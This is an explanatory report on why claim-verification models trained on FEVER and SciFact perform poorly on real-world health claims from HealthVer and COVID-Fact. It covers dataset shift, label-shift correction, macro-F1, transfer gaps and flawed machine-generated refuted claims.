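# Why fact-verification models trained on FEVER and SciFact do poorly on real-world health claims

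## How the models are trained and scored, and what can differ between datasets

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a given piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or does not settle it. It is the last step of automated fact-checking, after a system has searched a collection of documents and picked out the relevant sentences. Interest in verifying health claims grew during the COVID-19 pandemic, when false advice led some people to try unproven cures and human fact-checkers could not keep up with the volume.

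Researchers commonly train verification models on FEVER (2018), a large collection of claims about Wikipedia articles, or SciFact (2020), a much smaller collection of claims about biomedical papers. Annotators wrote the claims in both datasets from source texts, so these are *written claims*. Health claims on Reddit, in search results or in tweets are *found claims*, which people made in public before researchers collected them. Models trained on written claims tend to do badly on found ones. *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims* (Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2021) reports an example using its new dataset, HealthVer, which pairs COVID-19 claims from search results with sentences from scientific abstracts. A model trained on HealthVer scored 73.54 out of 100 on HealthVer's test set, while the same model trained on FEVER scored 36.26.

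Several differences between FEVER and HealthVer could each cause a loss like that, and they need different fixes. Telling them apart first requires knowing how the models are trained and on what data.

### The classifier

FEVER's three labels are SUPPORTED, REFUTED and NOT ENOUGH INFO. SciFact calls the third label NOINFO, and HealthVer calls it NEUTRAL. All three names mean "not enough information", or NEI, but Vladika and Matthes (2023) point out in *Scientific Fact-Checking* that the criteria for using this label differ between datasets.

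The usual model starts from a pretrained encoder, a neural network such as BERT or RoBERTa that has learned general patterns of language by predicting hidden words in a very large body of text. Sarrouti and colleagues join the claim and the evidence into one sequence, with a marker at the start and a separator between them. The encoder computes a vector for each token that depends on all the other tokens, so the vector for "vitamin D" in the claim carries information about what the evidence reports on vitamin D. A final layer converts the start marker's vector into three scores, one for each label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum, and the model predicts the label with the highest probability. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network on labelled examples so that it gives the correct label more probability.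 Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, use the same arrangement with RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters.

The network learns to assign labels only from the differences between the three groups of training examples, without being given a definition of "supports". The way people assemble those groups therefore matters a great deal.

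### FEVER: edited sentences from Wikipedia

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER* from sentences sampled from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. They gave the sentences to 50 annotators, all native speakers of US English. An annotator saw one sentence, along with the opening lines of the pages it linked to, and wrote claims that each stated a single fact about the subject of the page the sentence came from.

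The annotators then altered their claims in six ways: they rephrased a claim, negated it, swapped part of it for something similar or for something dissimilar, made it more specific, or made it more general. In the guidelines' example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" becomes "Barack Obama visited France" after a similar swap and "Obama has never been to the UK before" after negation. Some alterations leave a claim true, and others make it false or impossible to check. A typical false claim in FEVER is therefore a true sentence with one part changed. Many annotators found it hard to negate a claim without simply adding "not", so the interface eventually highlighted that word to discourage its use.

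In a separate step, annotators who knew the Wikipedia page, but not the original sentence, labelled each claim as supported, refuted or NEI. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified the decision. Thorne and colleagues set a strict standard, advising that "Shakira is Canadian" should be labelled NEI if the only evidence is a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. NEI claims have no recorded evidence, so anyone who trains a model on FEVER has to supply some for them.

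FEVER contains 185,445 claims, with an average length of 9.4 tokens. Annotators had to avoid cautious phrases such as "might be" and "it is reported that" when writing claims, and later additions to the guidelines told them to flag vague quantities like "many" or "rarely" and anything related to death or large recent disasters. Real-world health claims often contain such wording and topics. Sarrouti and colleagues give "Vitamins C and D may help your immune system fight COVID-19" as a typical example. It breaks the FEVER rules by using "may" and by stating two facts in one sentence.

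### SciFact: rewritten citations

SciFact's claims come from sentences in which one scientific article cites another. For *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) had life sciences students and experts in scientific language processing rewrite these sentences as short claims, each about one finding. For example, one source sentence calls for future studies of a signalling pathway in fat tissue and mentions in passing the role of the molecule IL-6 in heart disease. The resulting claim is "IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease." The writers did not see the cited paper's abstract, so they could not copy its wording.

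A cited paper normally agrees with the sentence that cites it, so SciFact needed another source of false claims. An expert wrote negations of existing claims, skipping any that would have needed an obvious word like "not". Most negations reverse the direction of an effect. For example, "A high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anemia" was changed to say that a high count raises vulnerability to severe anemia. Other annotators then compared each claim with the abstract of the cited paper. Where the abstract supported or refuted the claim, they marked the smallest sets of sentences that justified the label. NOINFO claims keep their cited abstract but have no marked sentences.

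SciFact has only 1,409 claims. Wadden and colleagues call them natural because each began as a sentence in a real article, but Sarrouti and colleagues count them as synthetic. By the definition above they are written claims, because an annotator chose the final wording and an expert wrote the false ones for the dataset. They are closer to health research than FEVER's claims are, and checking them often takes specialist knowledge, such as knowing that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly.

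### Four ways for a test set to differ

Write $x$ for a claim together with its evidence and $y$ for the label. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution $p(x,y)$, which factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Dataset shift is any difference between the distributions that the training and test data come from, and its types are classified by which factor of the distribution changes.

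In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, differs between the training and test data, but the right answer for each input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. For example, the training claims might use phrases like "hypertension increases the incidence of stroke", while the test claims say "high blood pressure can give you a stroke". Any annotator would give both claims the same label against the same abstract, but a model trained only on the clinical wording may still fail on the lay version.

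**Label shift** is a change in how often each label occurs, $p(y)$, while the distribution of examples within each label, $p(x\mid y)$, stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) uses the standard medical example of an outbreak, in which a patient with symptoms becomes more likely to have the disease, but the disease causes the same symptoms as before. In claim verification, the mix of labels often depends on the search engine. Sarrouti and colleagues found that plain keyword search returned more neutral evidence than supporting or refuting evidence, so they added a second model to re-rank the results. The claims stayed the same, and only the share of NEI pairs changed.

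**Concept shift** is a change in the labelling rule, $p(y\mid x)$, so that the same claim and evidence would receive a different label. For example, the claim about vitamins C and D might be paired with an abstract that finds a benefit for vitamin D and does not mention vitamin C. HealthVer would label this pair as supported, because its rule for a claim with several parts requires only that the evidence support one part and be neutral on the rest. FEVER's instructions require the selected sentences to give strong reason to believe the claim, so the label would probably be NEI. SciFact would have split the claim in two before labelling. A model that has learned FEVER's rule perfectly will therefore get the HealthVer pair wrong, and reading the evidence better will not help.

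A **shortcut** is a cue that predicts the label in one dataset because of how people built that dataset, and fails elsewhere. If the writers of false health claims tend to add "not", a model can learn that "not" signals a refuted claim, and it will then reject the true statement that antibiotics do not kill viruses. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a classifier perfectly separated real from fake news articles using only each article's subject tag, because the two groups had no subject tags in common.

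To check whether the wording of claims predicts their labels, researchers usually train a claim-only baseline, a model that never receives the evidence. On SciFact's development set, Wadden and colleagues' claim-only model labelled 44.5% of claims correctly, compared with 75.7% for the model that also had evidence. Always choosing the most common label would have been correct for 41% of claims, so the wording alone helped very little in predicting the label.

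The categories overlap in practice. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that when the input fully determines the label, a change in the label mix can also meet the definition of covariate shift. Claim verification comes close to that condition, since trained annotators agree on most claim-evidence pairs. Datasets can also differ in several ways at once. HealthVer differs from FEVER in its wording, its label mix and at least one labelling rule.

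### Correcting for a new label mix

Label shift is the one difference with a simple arithmetical repair. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, address the case of a classifier whose training data had the wrong label frequencies. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given an input is proportional to $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$. If $p(x\mid y)$ is the same in the source dataset (the one used for training) and in the target dataset (the one used for testing), it cancels, and only the ratio of label frequencies remains:

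$$p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{source}}(y\mid x)\times\frac{p_{\text{target}}(y)}{p_{\text{source}}(y)}$$

Pan and colleagues report that 52% of FEVER's claims are supported, 22% are refuted and 26% are labeled "not enough information" (NEI). HealthVer's test set has 671 supported pairs (37%), 425 refuted (23%) and 727 neutral (40%). Suppose a FEVER-trained model gives a pair probabilities of 0.40 for supported, 0.20 for refuted and 0.40 for NEI.

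| Label | Source frequency | Target frequency | Ratio | Model's output | Output × ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.712 | 0.40 | 0.285 | 0.26 |
| Refutes | 0.22 | 0.23 | 1.045 | 0.20 | 0.209 | 0.19 |
| NEI | 0.26 | 0.40 | 1.538 | 0.40 | 0.615 | 0.55 |

The products add up to 1.109, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. "Supports" and NEI were tied before, and now NEI is clearly ahead. Without the evenly balanced test claims, FEVER's training claims are closer to 55% "supports", 20% "refutes" and 25% NEI, and using those figures barely changes the result (0.23, 0.20, 0.57).

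The correction has little effect where the model is confident. An output of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 becomes roughly 0.96, 0.01 and 0.02, and the prediction does not change. Label shift therefore mostly harms predictions on pairs where the model is uncertain. The correction requires known label frequencies in the target dataset and calibrated probabilities, meaning that labels given a probability of 0.40 are right about 40% of the time. If the target frequencies are unknown, the method in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) estimates them by combining the model's predictions on unlabelled target examples with its known pattern of errors on source examples.

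Rescaling fails when examples of a label look different in the target dataset, because $p(x\mid y)$ then no longer cancels. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) gives the example of hospitals whose equipment differs, so that the same diagnosis produces different data. Refuted claims also differ between FEVER and HealthVer. In FEVER's guidelines, the claim "Schindler's List received no awards" is refuted by a sentence about the film's seven Academy Awards. In one refuted pair from HealthVer, the claim is "Vitamin D Lowers Your Risk of COVID-19" and the evidence is an analysis of 51 countries that found no correlation between vitamin D levels and recovery or death rates. A model trained on FEVER could easily label that pair NEI. Rescaling would then make the error worse, because it multiplies the probability of NEI by about 1.5.

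Adjusting for the label mix can still help when the assumption holds only approximately. *RLSbench* (2023) covers more than 500 pairs of datasets that differ both in their label mix and in what the examples with each label look like. Balancing the classes during training and then adjusting the classifier to the estimated target mix often raised the accuracy of existing adaptation methods by 2 to 10 percentage points when the mix had changed a lot.

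Verma shows how to measure the share of a drop in score that comes from a change in the proportions of real and fake articles. When the news classifier was tested on articles on new topics, its F1 score fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Verma then resampled the test articles to match the reference proportions, and the score rose to 0.9427, recovering about 13.6 of the 18.4 lost points without any change to the model.

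### Macro-F1 and the transfer gap

Plain accuracy, the share of correct predictions, rewards a model for doing well on the common labels. Most of the comparisons use macro-F1 instead. For each label, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high:

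$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, usually multiplied by 100. Pan and colleagues trained and tested a model on SciFact and got 61.87 for supported claims, 18.49 for refuted claims and 82.45 for NEI, which average to 54.27. The model was good at recognizing missing evidence but very poor at identifying refuted claims. Because each label counts for a third of the average, a rare label can change the score a lot. In PubHealth, a dataset of claims from fact-checking and news sites, only 4% of claims are NEI, but the NEI score still counts for a third of macro-F1.

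On HealthVer's test set, always answering NEI would give an accuracy of 40% but a macro-F1 of only 19, while picking labels at random would give a macro-F1 of about 33. The FEVER-trained model's macro-F1 of 36.26 is barely better than guessing.

Comparing a model's score on a new dataset with its score on the old one doesn't show whether the model transfers badly or the new test is harder for any model. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, a drop of 15 points each time. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and one trained on C scores 70 on C. The model trained on A is therefore 5 points worse than the B-trained model on B, but 5 points better than the C-trained model on C.

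The transfer gap is the in-domain score on the target dataset, from a model trained and tested there, minus the transferred model's score on the same test. Calderon and colleagues call this the target drop. Their source drop is the in-domain score on the source dataset minus that same transferred score. The source drop therefore equals the target drop plus the difference between the source and target in-domain scores.

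The source drop and the transfer gap differ widely in Pan and colleagues' results. Their FEVER-trained model scores 89.28 on FEVER and 56.15 on SciFact, a source drop of 33 points. The transfer gap is about minus 2, because the SciFact-trained model scores slightly lower on SciFact, at 54.27.

The in-domain score is only a rough estimate of what is achievable, especially when the target has few training examples. Pan and colleagues trained their SciFact model on 868 claims. Wadden and colleagues measured accuracy on SciFact at 67.6% after training on FEVER, 75.7% after training on SciFact, and 81.9% after training on FEVER and then SciFact. The transfer gap is therefore 8 points against the ordinary in-domain model and 14 against the best one. HealthVer has 10,590 training pairs, so its in-domain score is a more reliable reference. Its gap from FEVER is about 37 points (73.54 minus 36.26).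 When the target has no training data, researchers can't compute the transfer gap and can only report the source drop.

Calderon and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much a change of topic and style alone lowers performance. One of their seven tasks is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text follows from another and closely resembles claim verification. They trained RoBERTa-large on one genre of a dataset and tested it on another, using five genres that included fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. All five had the same labels and annotation procedure. The average drop was 1.48 points and the largest transfer gap was 2.89. In a sentiment task whose data came partly from separate annotation projects, the average drop was 23.90 points, although the topics also differed there. The comparison is loose because Wikipedia is probably further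 from virology abstracts than fiction is from phone calls, but a 37-point gap still looks too large to come from a change of subject matter alone.

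## COVID-Fact: Reddit claims in lay, scientific and policy language

Training on FEVER falls short by a similar margin on a second collection of pandemic claims. Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021), in *COVID-Fact*, assembled 4,086 claims, starting from the titles of Reddit posts. Their classifier scored an F1 of 82 on this data when trained on COVID-Fact and 47 when trained on FEVER, a gap of 35 points. They attributed the gap to the claims' mix of scientific findings, lay statements and public health news. However, a language model wrote two thirds of the claims, and its mistakes may explain much of the gap.

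### From post titles to claims

The forum r/COVID19 required every post to link to a source, such as a peer-reviewed paper, a preprint or a government report. According to Vice, it focused on academic articles and studies, while r/Coronavirus carried news stories. Saakyan and colleagues used the post titles as candidate claims and the linked pages as sources of evidence.

COVID-Fact began with 22,646 Reddit posts. A grammatical filter removed questions and titles without a main verb, such as "B cell memory: understanding COVID-19", leaving 6,154. Further filters removed posts that moderators had taken down, posts with an upvote ratio below 0.7, posts linking to sites outside the 50,000 most visited, and posts whose linked page was not among the first five Google results for the title. This left 1,526 claims, which three computer science students cut to 1,407 by hand.

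For each claim, the researchers gathered text from the linked page and the other top Google results. A sentence-similarity model picked the five sentences closest in meaning to the claim, and crowd workers marked the ones that supported it. The researchers discarded 111 claims for which the workers found no support or could not agree, leaving 1,296. When new workers repeated the task for 100 claims, the two groups agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the labels on the true claims are also somewhat noisy.

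The titles differ a lot in wording and subject. "Loss of smell is a symptom of COVID-19" is a lay claim. The same finding in technical language reads "Emerging evidence supports recently acquired anosmia and hyposmia as symptoms of COVID-19." Some technical titles have no obvious lay version, such as one that links altered blood cell traits to a genetic region involved in severe COVID-19. Other titles report news from public health agencies, such as a warning from the US CDC that a new strain found in the UK "could already be circulating undetected" in the United States.

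The CDC title is a different type of claim from the others. It could mean that the agency made a statement, which a news report can confirm, or that the strain may be spreading, which takes laboratory data to establish. SciFact has no claims like it, because its claims come from citations between papers. *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023), which pairs claims from news articles with journal abstracts, excludes facts that need no scientific proof, such as a government publishing a mask policy. A system for checking what people read about health would encounter both scientific claims and reports of what an agency said or did.

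Some of the "Reddit claims" in COVID-Fact are in scientists' words. For example, "Closed environments facilitate secondary transmission of coronavirus disease 2019" is copied from the title of a preprint by Nishiura, Oshitani and colleagues. Claims like this one are closer to SciFact's than the word "Reddit" suggests.

### False claims made by changing one word

Posts that passed all these filters were presumably true, so Saakyan and colleagues had to produce false claims. They automated this step, which annotators did by hand for FEVER and SciFact. First, they fine-tuned BERT to classify SciFact's claims as supported or refuted. Then they used the model's attention weights, which show how much each word influences its output, to find the most important words in a COVID-19 claim. The top three words included 68% of those that human annotators chose as likely to reverse a claim's meaning,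 compared with 54% for a standard keyword extractor.

The researchers then hid one important word and had a RoBERTa model, further trained on coronavirus papers, fill the blank with 10 to 30 alternatives. Another RoBERTa model, trained on MNLI, scored how strongly each new sentence contradicted the original. MNLI is a general collection of sentence pairs, labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers kept up to three sentences that scored above 0.9. In Saakyan and colleagues' example, changing "facilitate" to "prevent" in the claim about closed environments produced a contradiction score of 99.8%.

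The evidence for the original claim then served as evidence against the altered one. This method produced 2,790 refuted claims, or 68% of the dataset. Under this report's definitions, only the supported claims are found claims. Nobody posted the refuted ones, so COVID-Fact doesn't test a model on the falsehoods that people spread about the virus.

### The scores and what they mean

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on different datasets and tested each model on 130 supported and 274 refuted claims. There is no NEI label. The scores below are for gold evidence, the sentences crowd workers chose. The last two rows are calculated from the label counts.

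| Training data | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 48.3 | 47 |
| SciFact | 56.9 | 57 |
| MNLI | 61.3 | 64 |
| COVID-Fact | 83.5 | 82 |
| COVID-Fact and SciFact | 82.2 | 81 |
| COVID-Fact and FEVER | 74.8 | 70 |
| COVID-Fact, claims without evidence | 67.5 | 40 |
| None: always answer "refuted" | 67.8 | 40 |
| None: toss a coin | 50 | 48 |

A model that always answered "refuted" would be right on 274 of 404 claims, or 67.8%. Its F1 would be 0.81 on refuted claims (precision 0.678, recall 1) and zero on supported claims, for a macro-F1 of about 0.40. The claim-only baseline has almost exactly these scores, which suggests that it learned to call nearly everything refuted. A claim's label is therefore hard to predict from its wording alone, even though a machine wrote all the false claims.

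All three transferred models got fewer claims right than they would have by labelling every claim "refuted". Random guessing, at 50% accuracy, is a fairer baseline, since the models had no way to know that most test claims were refuted. With 404 claims, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 2.5 points, so the FEVER-trained model's 48.3% is indistinguishable from guessing. The SciFact-trained model's 56.9% is better than guessing, but only by about 28 claims.

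The MNLI row lists a macro-F1 of 64.2 and an accuracy of 61.3%, but macro-F1 can't be higher than accuracy when there are only two labels. The researchers may have averaged F1 differently for this row, or the model may have been able to answer "neutral" as well. Accuracy is the safer figure to compare.

Saakyan and colleagues trained each model for ten epochs, or passes through the data, and kept the version that did best on COVID-Fact's validation set. The transferred models therefore had some help from the target data, so strict direct transfer might score lower. Pan and colleagues, who also used RoBERTa-large, got an F1 of 64.0 from FEVER and 26.6 from SciFact, the reverse of the order Saakyan and colleagues found. Their SciFact score is close to the 24 that a model would get by always answering "supported". The size of the gap depends on the training run as well as the datasets.

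Replacing the gold evidence with the top five sentences from the researchers' own search made little difference, with the COVID-Fact model scoring 83 and the FEVER model 45. This only weakly suggests that the quality of the evidence doesn't matter, because the same search procedure had supplied the crowd workers' candidate sentences.

Adding FEVER to the training data lowered F1 from 82 to 70. The drop may be due to FEVER's size rather than to anything harmful that models learn from it. COVID-Fact has 3,263 training claims and FEVER has more than 145,000. Training took about ten hours with FEVER and half an hour without it, so Wikipedia claims probably dominated. The order of training also seems to matter. Training on FEVER first helped on SciFact, as the previous section reported, and Wang and colleagues saw small gains when they trained on other datasets before Check-COVID. Saakyan and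 colleagues do not say whether they pooled FEVER and COVID-Fact or trained on them in sequence.

### Does the mix of claims explain the gap?

The COVID-Fact paper attributes the models' poor performance to specialist vocabulary and to the mix of claims in its dataset. FEVER covers general claims and SciFact covers scientific ones, while COVID-Fact has both. Both differences are examples of the covariate shift described in the previous section.

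If differences in language explain the poor results, the SciFact-trained model should do well on technical titles and badly on lay and policy ones, and the FEVER-trained model should show the opposite pattern. In the COVID-Fact paper, Saakyan and colleagues give no scores by type of claim, but a rough comparison was possible because their released data keeps each post's "flair", a tag such as "Preprint", "Epidemiology" or "Government Agency". A flair describes a post's source or topic rather than its wording, so someone would still have to sort lay claims from technical ones by hand.

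The overall scores only partly fit the explanation. SciFact's vocabulary is much closer to COVID-Fact's than FEVER's is, and the SciFact-trained model scored 10 points higher than the FEVER-trained one. But the MNLI-trained model was more accurate than either, even though MNLI has no special connection to medicine. The test unfairly favored this model, because a model trained on MNLI had selected COVID-Fact's false claims for seeming contradictory. Even so, it got only 61.3% right.

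The best evidence in the COVID-Fact paper is the reverse transfer, from COVID-Fact to SciFact. A model trained on COVID-Fact got an F1 of 80 on SciFact's supported and refuted claims, against 83 for a model trained on SciFact. The paper's explanation is that COVID-Fact includes enough scientific claims to prepare a model for SciFact, while SciFact has no lay or policy claims to prepare one for COVID-Fact. *MULTIVERS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) found the same asymmetry, though smaller, with a different model, which lost 13 points going from COVID-Fact to SciFact and about 19 in the other direction.

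Other differences between the datasets could produce the same asymmetry. COVID-Fact has more than five times as many supported and refuted training claims as SciFact, and a larger training set usually transfers better. The datasets are also related, because a model trained on SciFact chose which words to replace in COVID-Fact. In both, most false claims reverse the direction of an effect. A model that has learned to detect "prevent" in place of "facilitate" is therefore well suited to SciFact's false claims, whatever mix of lay and technical language it was trained on.

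The reverse transfer also helps to rule out label shift as the main cause. Leaving out NEI, about 70% of FEVER's claims and 66% of SciFact's are supported, compared with 32% of COVID-Fact's. By the rescaling formula in the previous section, a FEVER-trained model that gives a pair probabilities of 0.80 for supported and 0.20 for refuted should have given 0.45 and 0.55. Correcting for this could flip many moderately confident predictions. But the label mix also reverses when a model trained on COVID-Fact is tested on SciFact, and that model lost only three points. A reversed label mix therefore seems to do little damage to a model that can tell the two labels apart.

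### When "refuted" claims are not refuted

The false claims are a more serious problem. Saakyan and colleagues tested their filter by showing crowd workers 150 original claims with five altered versions of each. At the threshold they chose, 76% of the versions that passed counted as contradictions. However, they had asked the workers whether the original claim implied the altered one, and a claim can fail to follow from another without contradicting it. For example, changing "people" to "mice" in a claim about a treatment produces a claim that the original doesn't imply, but evidence about people neither supports nor refutes it, so with three labels the pair would be NEI.

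When Wadden and colleagues prepared the data for their MULTIVERS model, they inspected the altered claims by hand and found that only about a third were truly refuted. Most of the others were ungrammatical or had irrelevant evidence. In one case, the procedure changed the antibody cocktail "Regn-cov2" to the nonexistent "On-cov2". In another, it changed a claim that immunity lasts six months after infection to say six weeks, which the same evidence still supports.

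In *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022) altered 100 claims with a version of COVID-Fact's method and had annotators rate them. Of the 83 that were readable, the annotators judged 10 to be definitely false given the original, 64 possibly true and 9 definitely true. The result probably makes COVID-Fact look worse than it is, because Wright and colleagues used the weaker keyword extractor and started from dense scientific sentences. But their own method, which swaps in related terms from a medical database, produced only 15 definite contradictions out of 93 readable claims, so reliably false claims are evidently hard to generate automatically.

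The faulty labels could substantially lower an accurate reader's score. If a third of the 274 refuted test claims are truly refuted, there are about 91 real contradictions and 183 faulty ones. A perfect reader who answered "refuted" only when the evidence contradicted the claim, and "supported" otherwise, would match the labels on all 130 supported claims and the 91 real contradictions, or 221 of 404 (55%). A reader who answered "refuted" whenever the evidence failed to support the claim would score far higher, because most of the faulty claims would then match their labels.

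The SciFact-trained model scored 56.9%, close to the first reader's score. It could have interpreted the evidence fairly well and still lost more than 40 points to faulty labels, or it could have interpreted the evidence badly. A breakdown of errors by label would help to decide between these explanations, but Saakyan and colleagues do not report one. The FEVER-trained model scored below even the first reader, so faulty labels can't be its only problem.

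The same estimate implies that the model trained on COVID-Fact learned a different meaning of "refuted". It got about 337 claims right, and at most 221 of those can be supported claims and real contradictions, so it must have answered "refuted" for at least 116 of the faulty claims. It probably learned to call a claim refuted when one of its words fits badly with the evidence. That rule works in COVID-Fact because the evidence was chosen to resemble the original claim, and often only the replacement word doesn't match. FEVER's annotators would have labelled many such pairs NEI, so this is concept shift, and part of the 35-point gap reflects familiarity with COVID-Fact's labels.

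The paper's error analysis is consistent with that rule, although it covers only the best models and not the transferred ones. COVID-Fact attributes the remaining mistakes to difficulty with cause and effect, common sense and scientific background. In both of its examples, the model labeled a supported claim as refuted, and the evidence is worded differently from the claim. One claim says that the virus is "not detectable" in the vaginal fluid of women with severe COVID-19, and the evidence says that samples from all 10 patients tested negative. The other says that the drug baricitinib "restrains the immune dysregulation" in patients, while the evidence describes correcting immune abnormalities.

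Unfamiliar wording and pandemic vocabulary are probably not the main obstacle, since a model trained on COVID-Fact did poorly on other claims about COVID-19. When Wadden and colleagues tested models on HealthVer's supported and refuted claims, the one trained on COVID-Fact scored 36 points below the one trained on HealthVer. A model trained on SciFact, which has far fewer claims about the pandemic, scored only 16 points below the HealthVer model.

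## HealthVer: claims taken from search results

HealthVer avoids COVID-Fact's problem of machine-written falsehoods because its claims, including the refuted ones, come from text that people had already published on the web. Jafari and Allan (2024), in *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection*, contrast it with most other datasets, whose refuted claims usually negate supported ones. HealthVer should therefore be a better test of whether training on claims written for a dataset prepares a model for claims found on the web. However, its annotators also followed different labelling rules, which confounds the comparison.

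### From search questions to labelled pairs

Sarrouti and colleagues, who worked at the US National Library of Medicine, began with 80 popular questions about COVID-19, such as "Does garlic protect against covid-19" and "Can 5G technology cause COVID-19?" They took some from TREC, a long-running evaluation programme for search systems, and others from the related questions that Bing suggests. For each question they collected the text snippets from Bing's top 40 results. Three of the researchers picked out 1,855 claims from these snippets, mostly from news articles, blog posts and social media. The claims average 19 words, about twice the length of FEVER's.

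The annotators still decided where a claim began and ended. One snippet reported that 27 scientists had condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The claim in the dataset is only "COVID-19 does not have a natural origin".

The evidence comes from CORD-19, a collection of research papers on coronaviruses. For each question, a keyword search found 1,000 papers, and a neural model re-ranked them to select the top ten. Annotators read the ten abstracts, copied up to four passages per abstract for each claim, and labelled each claim-passage pair SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NEUTRAL. For NEUTRAL pairs, the instructions encouraged them to choose passages that were relevant but did not settle the claim. The resulting 14,330 pairs use only 738 passages.

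Each HealthVer passage appears with about 19 different claims on average. For example, one passage that names bats or pangolins as possible original hosts of the COVID-19 virus supports the claim that the virus may have come from those animals, refutes the claim that it has no natural origin, and is neutral on whether the first known cases were in Wuhan.

Sarrouti and colleagues set aside 230 claims for testing and 230 for validation, splitting the data by claim, not by question, to keep the labels balanced. Because claims share passages and about three quarters of the claims went into the training set, almost every test passage must also appear there with other claims. Training on HealthVer therefore exposes a model to the test's topics and most of its evidence, which raises the in-domain score, and with it the transfer gap, by an unknown amount.

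To check the labels, Sarrouti and colleagues had 603 pairs annotated again and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, close to SciFact's 0.75. This measures agreement only on the label, not on the choice of passage. They also give an example that could reasonably receive any of the three labels. The claim is "COVID-19 Cases Drop in Warm Weather, But Not Much", and the evidence is that each extra degree Celsius reduces growth by 13 to 17 cases a day.

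### Partial support counts as support

Many claims taken from search results state more than one fact. HealthVer's annotators chose SUPPORTS if the evidence supported one part and was neutral on the rest, as in the earlier example about vitamins C and D. They chose REFUTES if the evidence refuted any part.

One test claim is that ferrets can catch the coronavirus and might pass it to other ferrets, but that poultry and pigs do not appear to be at risk. The evidence is an experiment showing that ferrets and cats are highly susceptible and can transmit the virus. The evidence does not mention poultry or pigs, but the correct label is SUPPORTS.

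SciFact has no such claims, and Wadden and colleagues also require the evidence to imply the whole claim. Under that rule, the ferret pair would be labeled NOINFO. The two datasets would therefore label the same pair differently, which is a concept shift.

As usual, a claim that joins two facts is refuted if either fact is false, so the shift affects only the border between SUPPORTS and NEUTRAL. FEVER's single-fact claims include no partly supported ones, so it is hard to predict how a model trained on them would label the ferret pair.

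HealthVer's annotators also seem to have used REFUTES more freely than FEVER's. They labelled the claim "coronavirus is man-made" as refuted by a passage naming bats and pangolins as the virus's probable hosts. As in the Shakira example, FEVER's cautious standard would probably require NEI, because an animal host does not strictly rule out later human modification. They also chose REFUTES for the claim "Surgical Masks Stop Transmission Of COVID-19 From Symptomatic People" when the evidence was hamster experiments in which mask material cut transmission to between 17% and 25%. That label makes sense only if "stop" means "stop completely".

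### Scores in both directions

Sarrouti and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on each of four datasets and tested it on HealthVer's 1,823 test pairs. They also tested the HealthVer-trained model on the other three datasets. In the table, the first pair of columns shows how a model trained on each dataset performs on HealthVer, and the second pair shows how the HealthVer-trained model performs on that dataset. The bottom row is calculated from the label counts.

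| Other dataset | Macro-F1 on HealthVer after training on it | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 on it after training on HealthVer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 36.26 | 40.59 | 60.97 | 65.77 |
| SciFact | 36.62 | 39.33 | 46.78 | 54.81 |
| PubHealth | 25.70 | 28.63 | 29.37 | 38.57 |
| HealthVer itself | 73.54 | 74.82 | 73.54 | 74.82 |
| No training: always answer NEUTRAL | 19.0 | 39.9 | | |

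The FEVER-trained model got about 740 pairs right, 13 more than it would have by answering NEUTRAL every time. The SciFact-trained model got about 10 fewer. The standard error of accuracy is about 1.1 percentage points, so neither model is reliably more or less accurate than always answering NEUTRAL. Their macro-F1 is well above the 19 that strategy would score only because they use all three labels.

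Sarrouti and colleagues conclude that training on SciFact works better than training on FEVER, and that this supports their hypothesis about in-domain claims. But SciFact leads by only 0.36 points of macro-F1, and FEVER is ahead on accuracy. The 37-point gap between training on either dataset and training on HealthVer itself is stronger evidence for their hypothesis.

Some of what the model learned from FEVER carries over to HealthVer. Its macro-recall, the average of its recall on the three labels, was 45.1, against 33.3 for guessing or always giving the same answer. Its macro-recall was also higher than its accuracy, which favours the common labels, so the model did best on HealthVer's rarest label, REFUTES. The scores and label counts imply that it found between 69% and 81% of the refuted pairs and, if it did equally well on the other two labels, only about 30% of each. The losses therefore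 fall mainly on supported and neutral pairs, and HealthVer's rule on partial support moves the boundary between those two labels. The rule may have caused these losses, or the model may simply have learned to recognise neutral evidence poorly.

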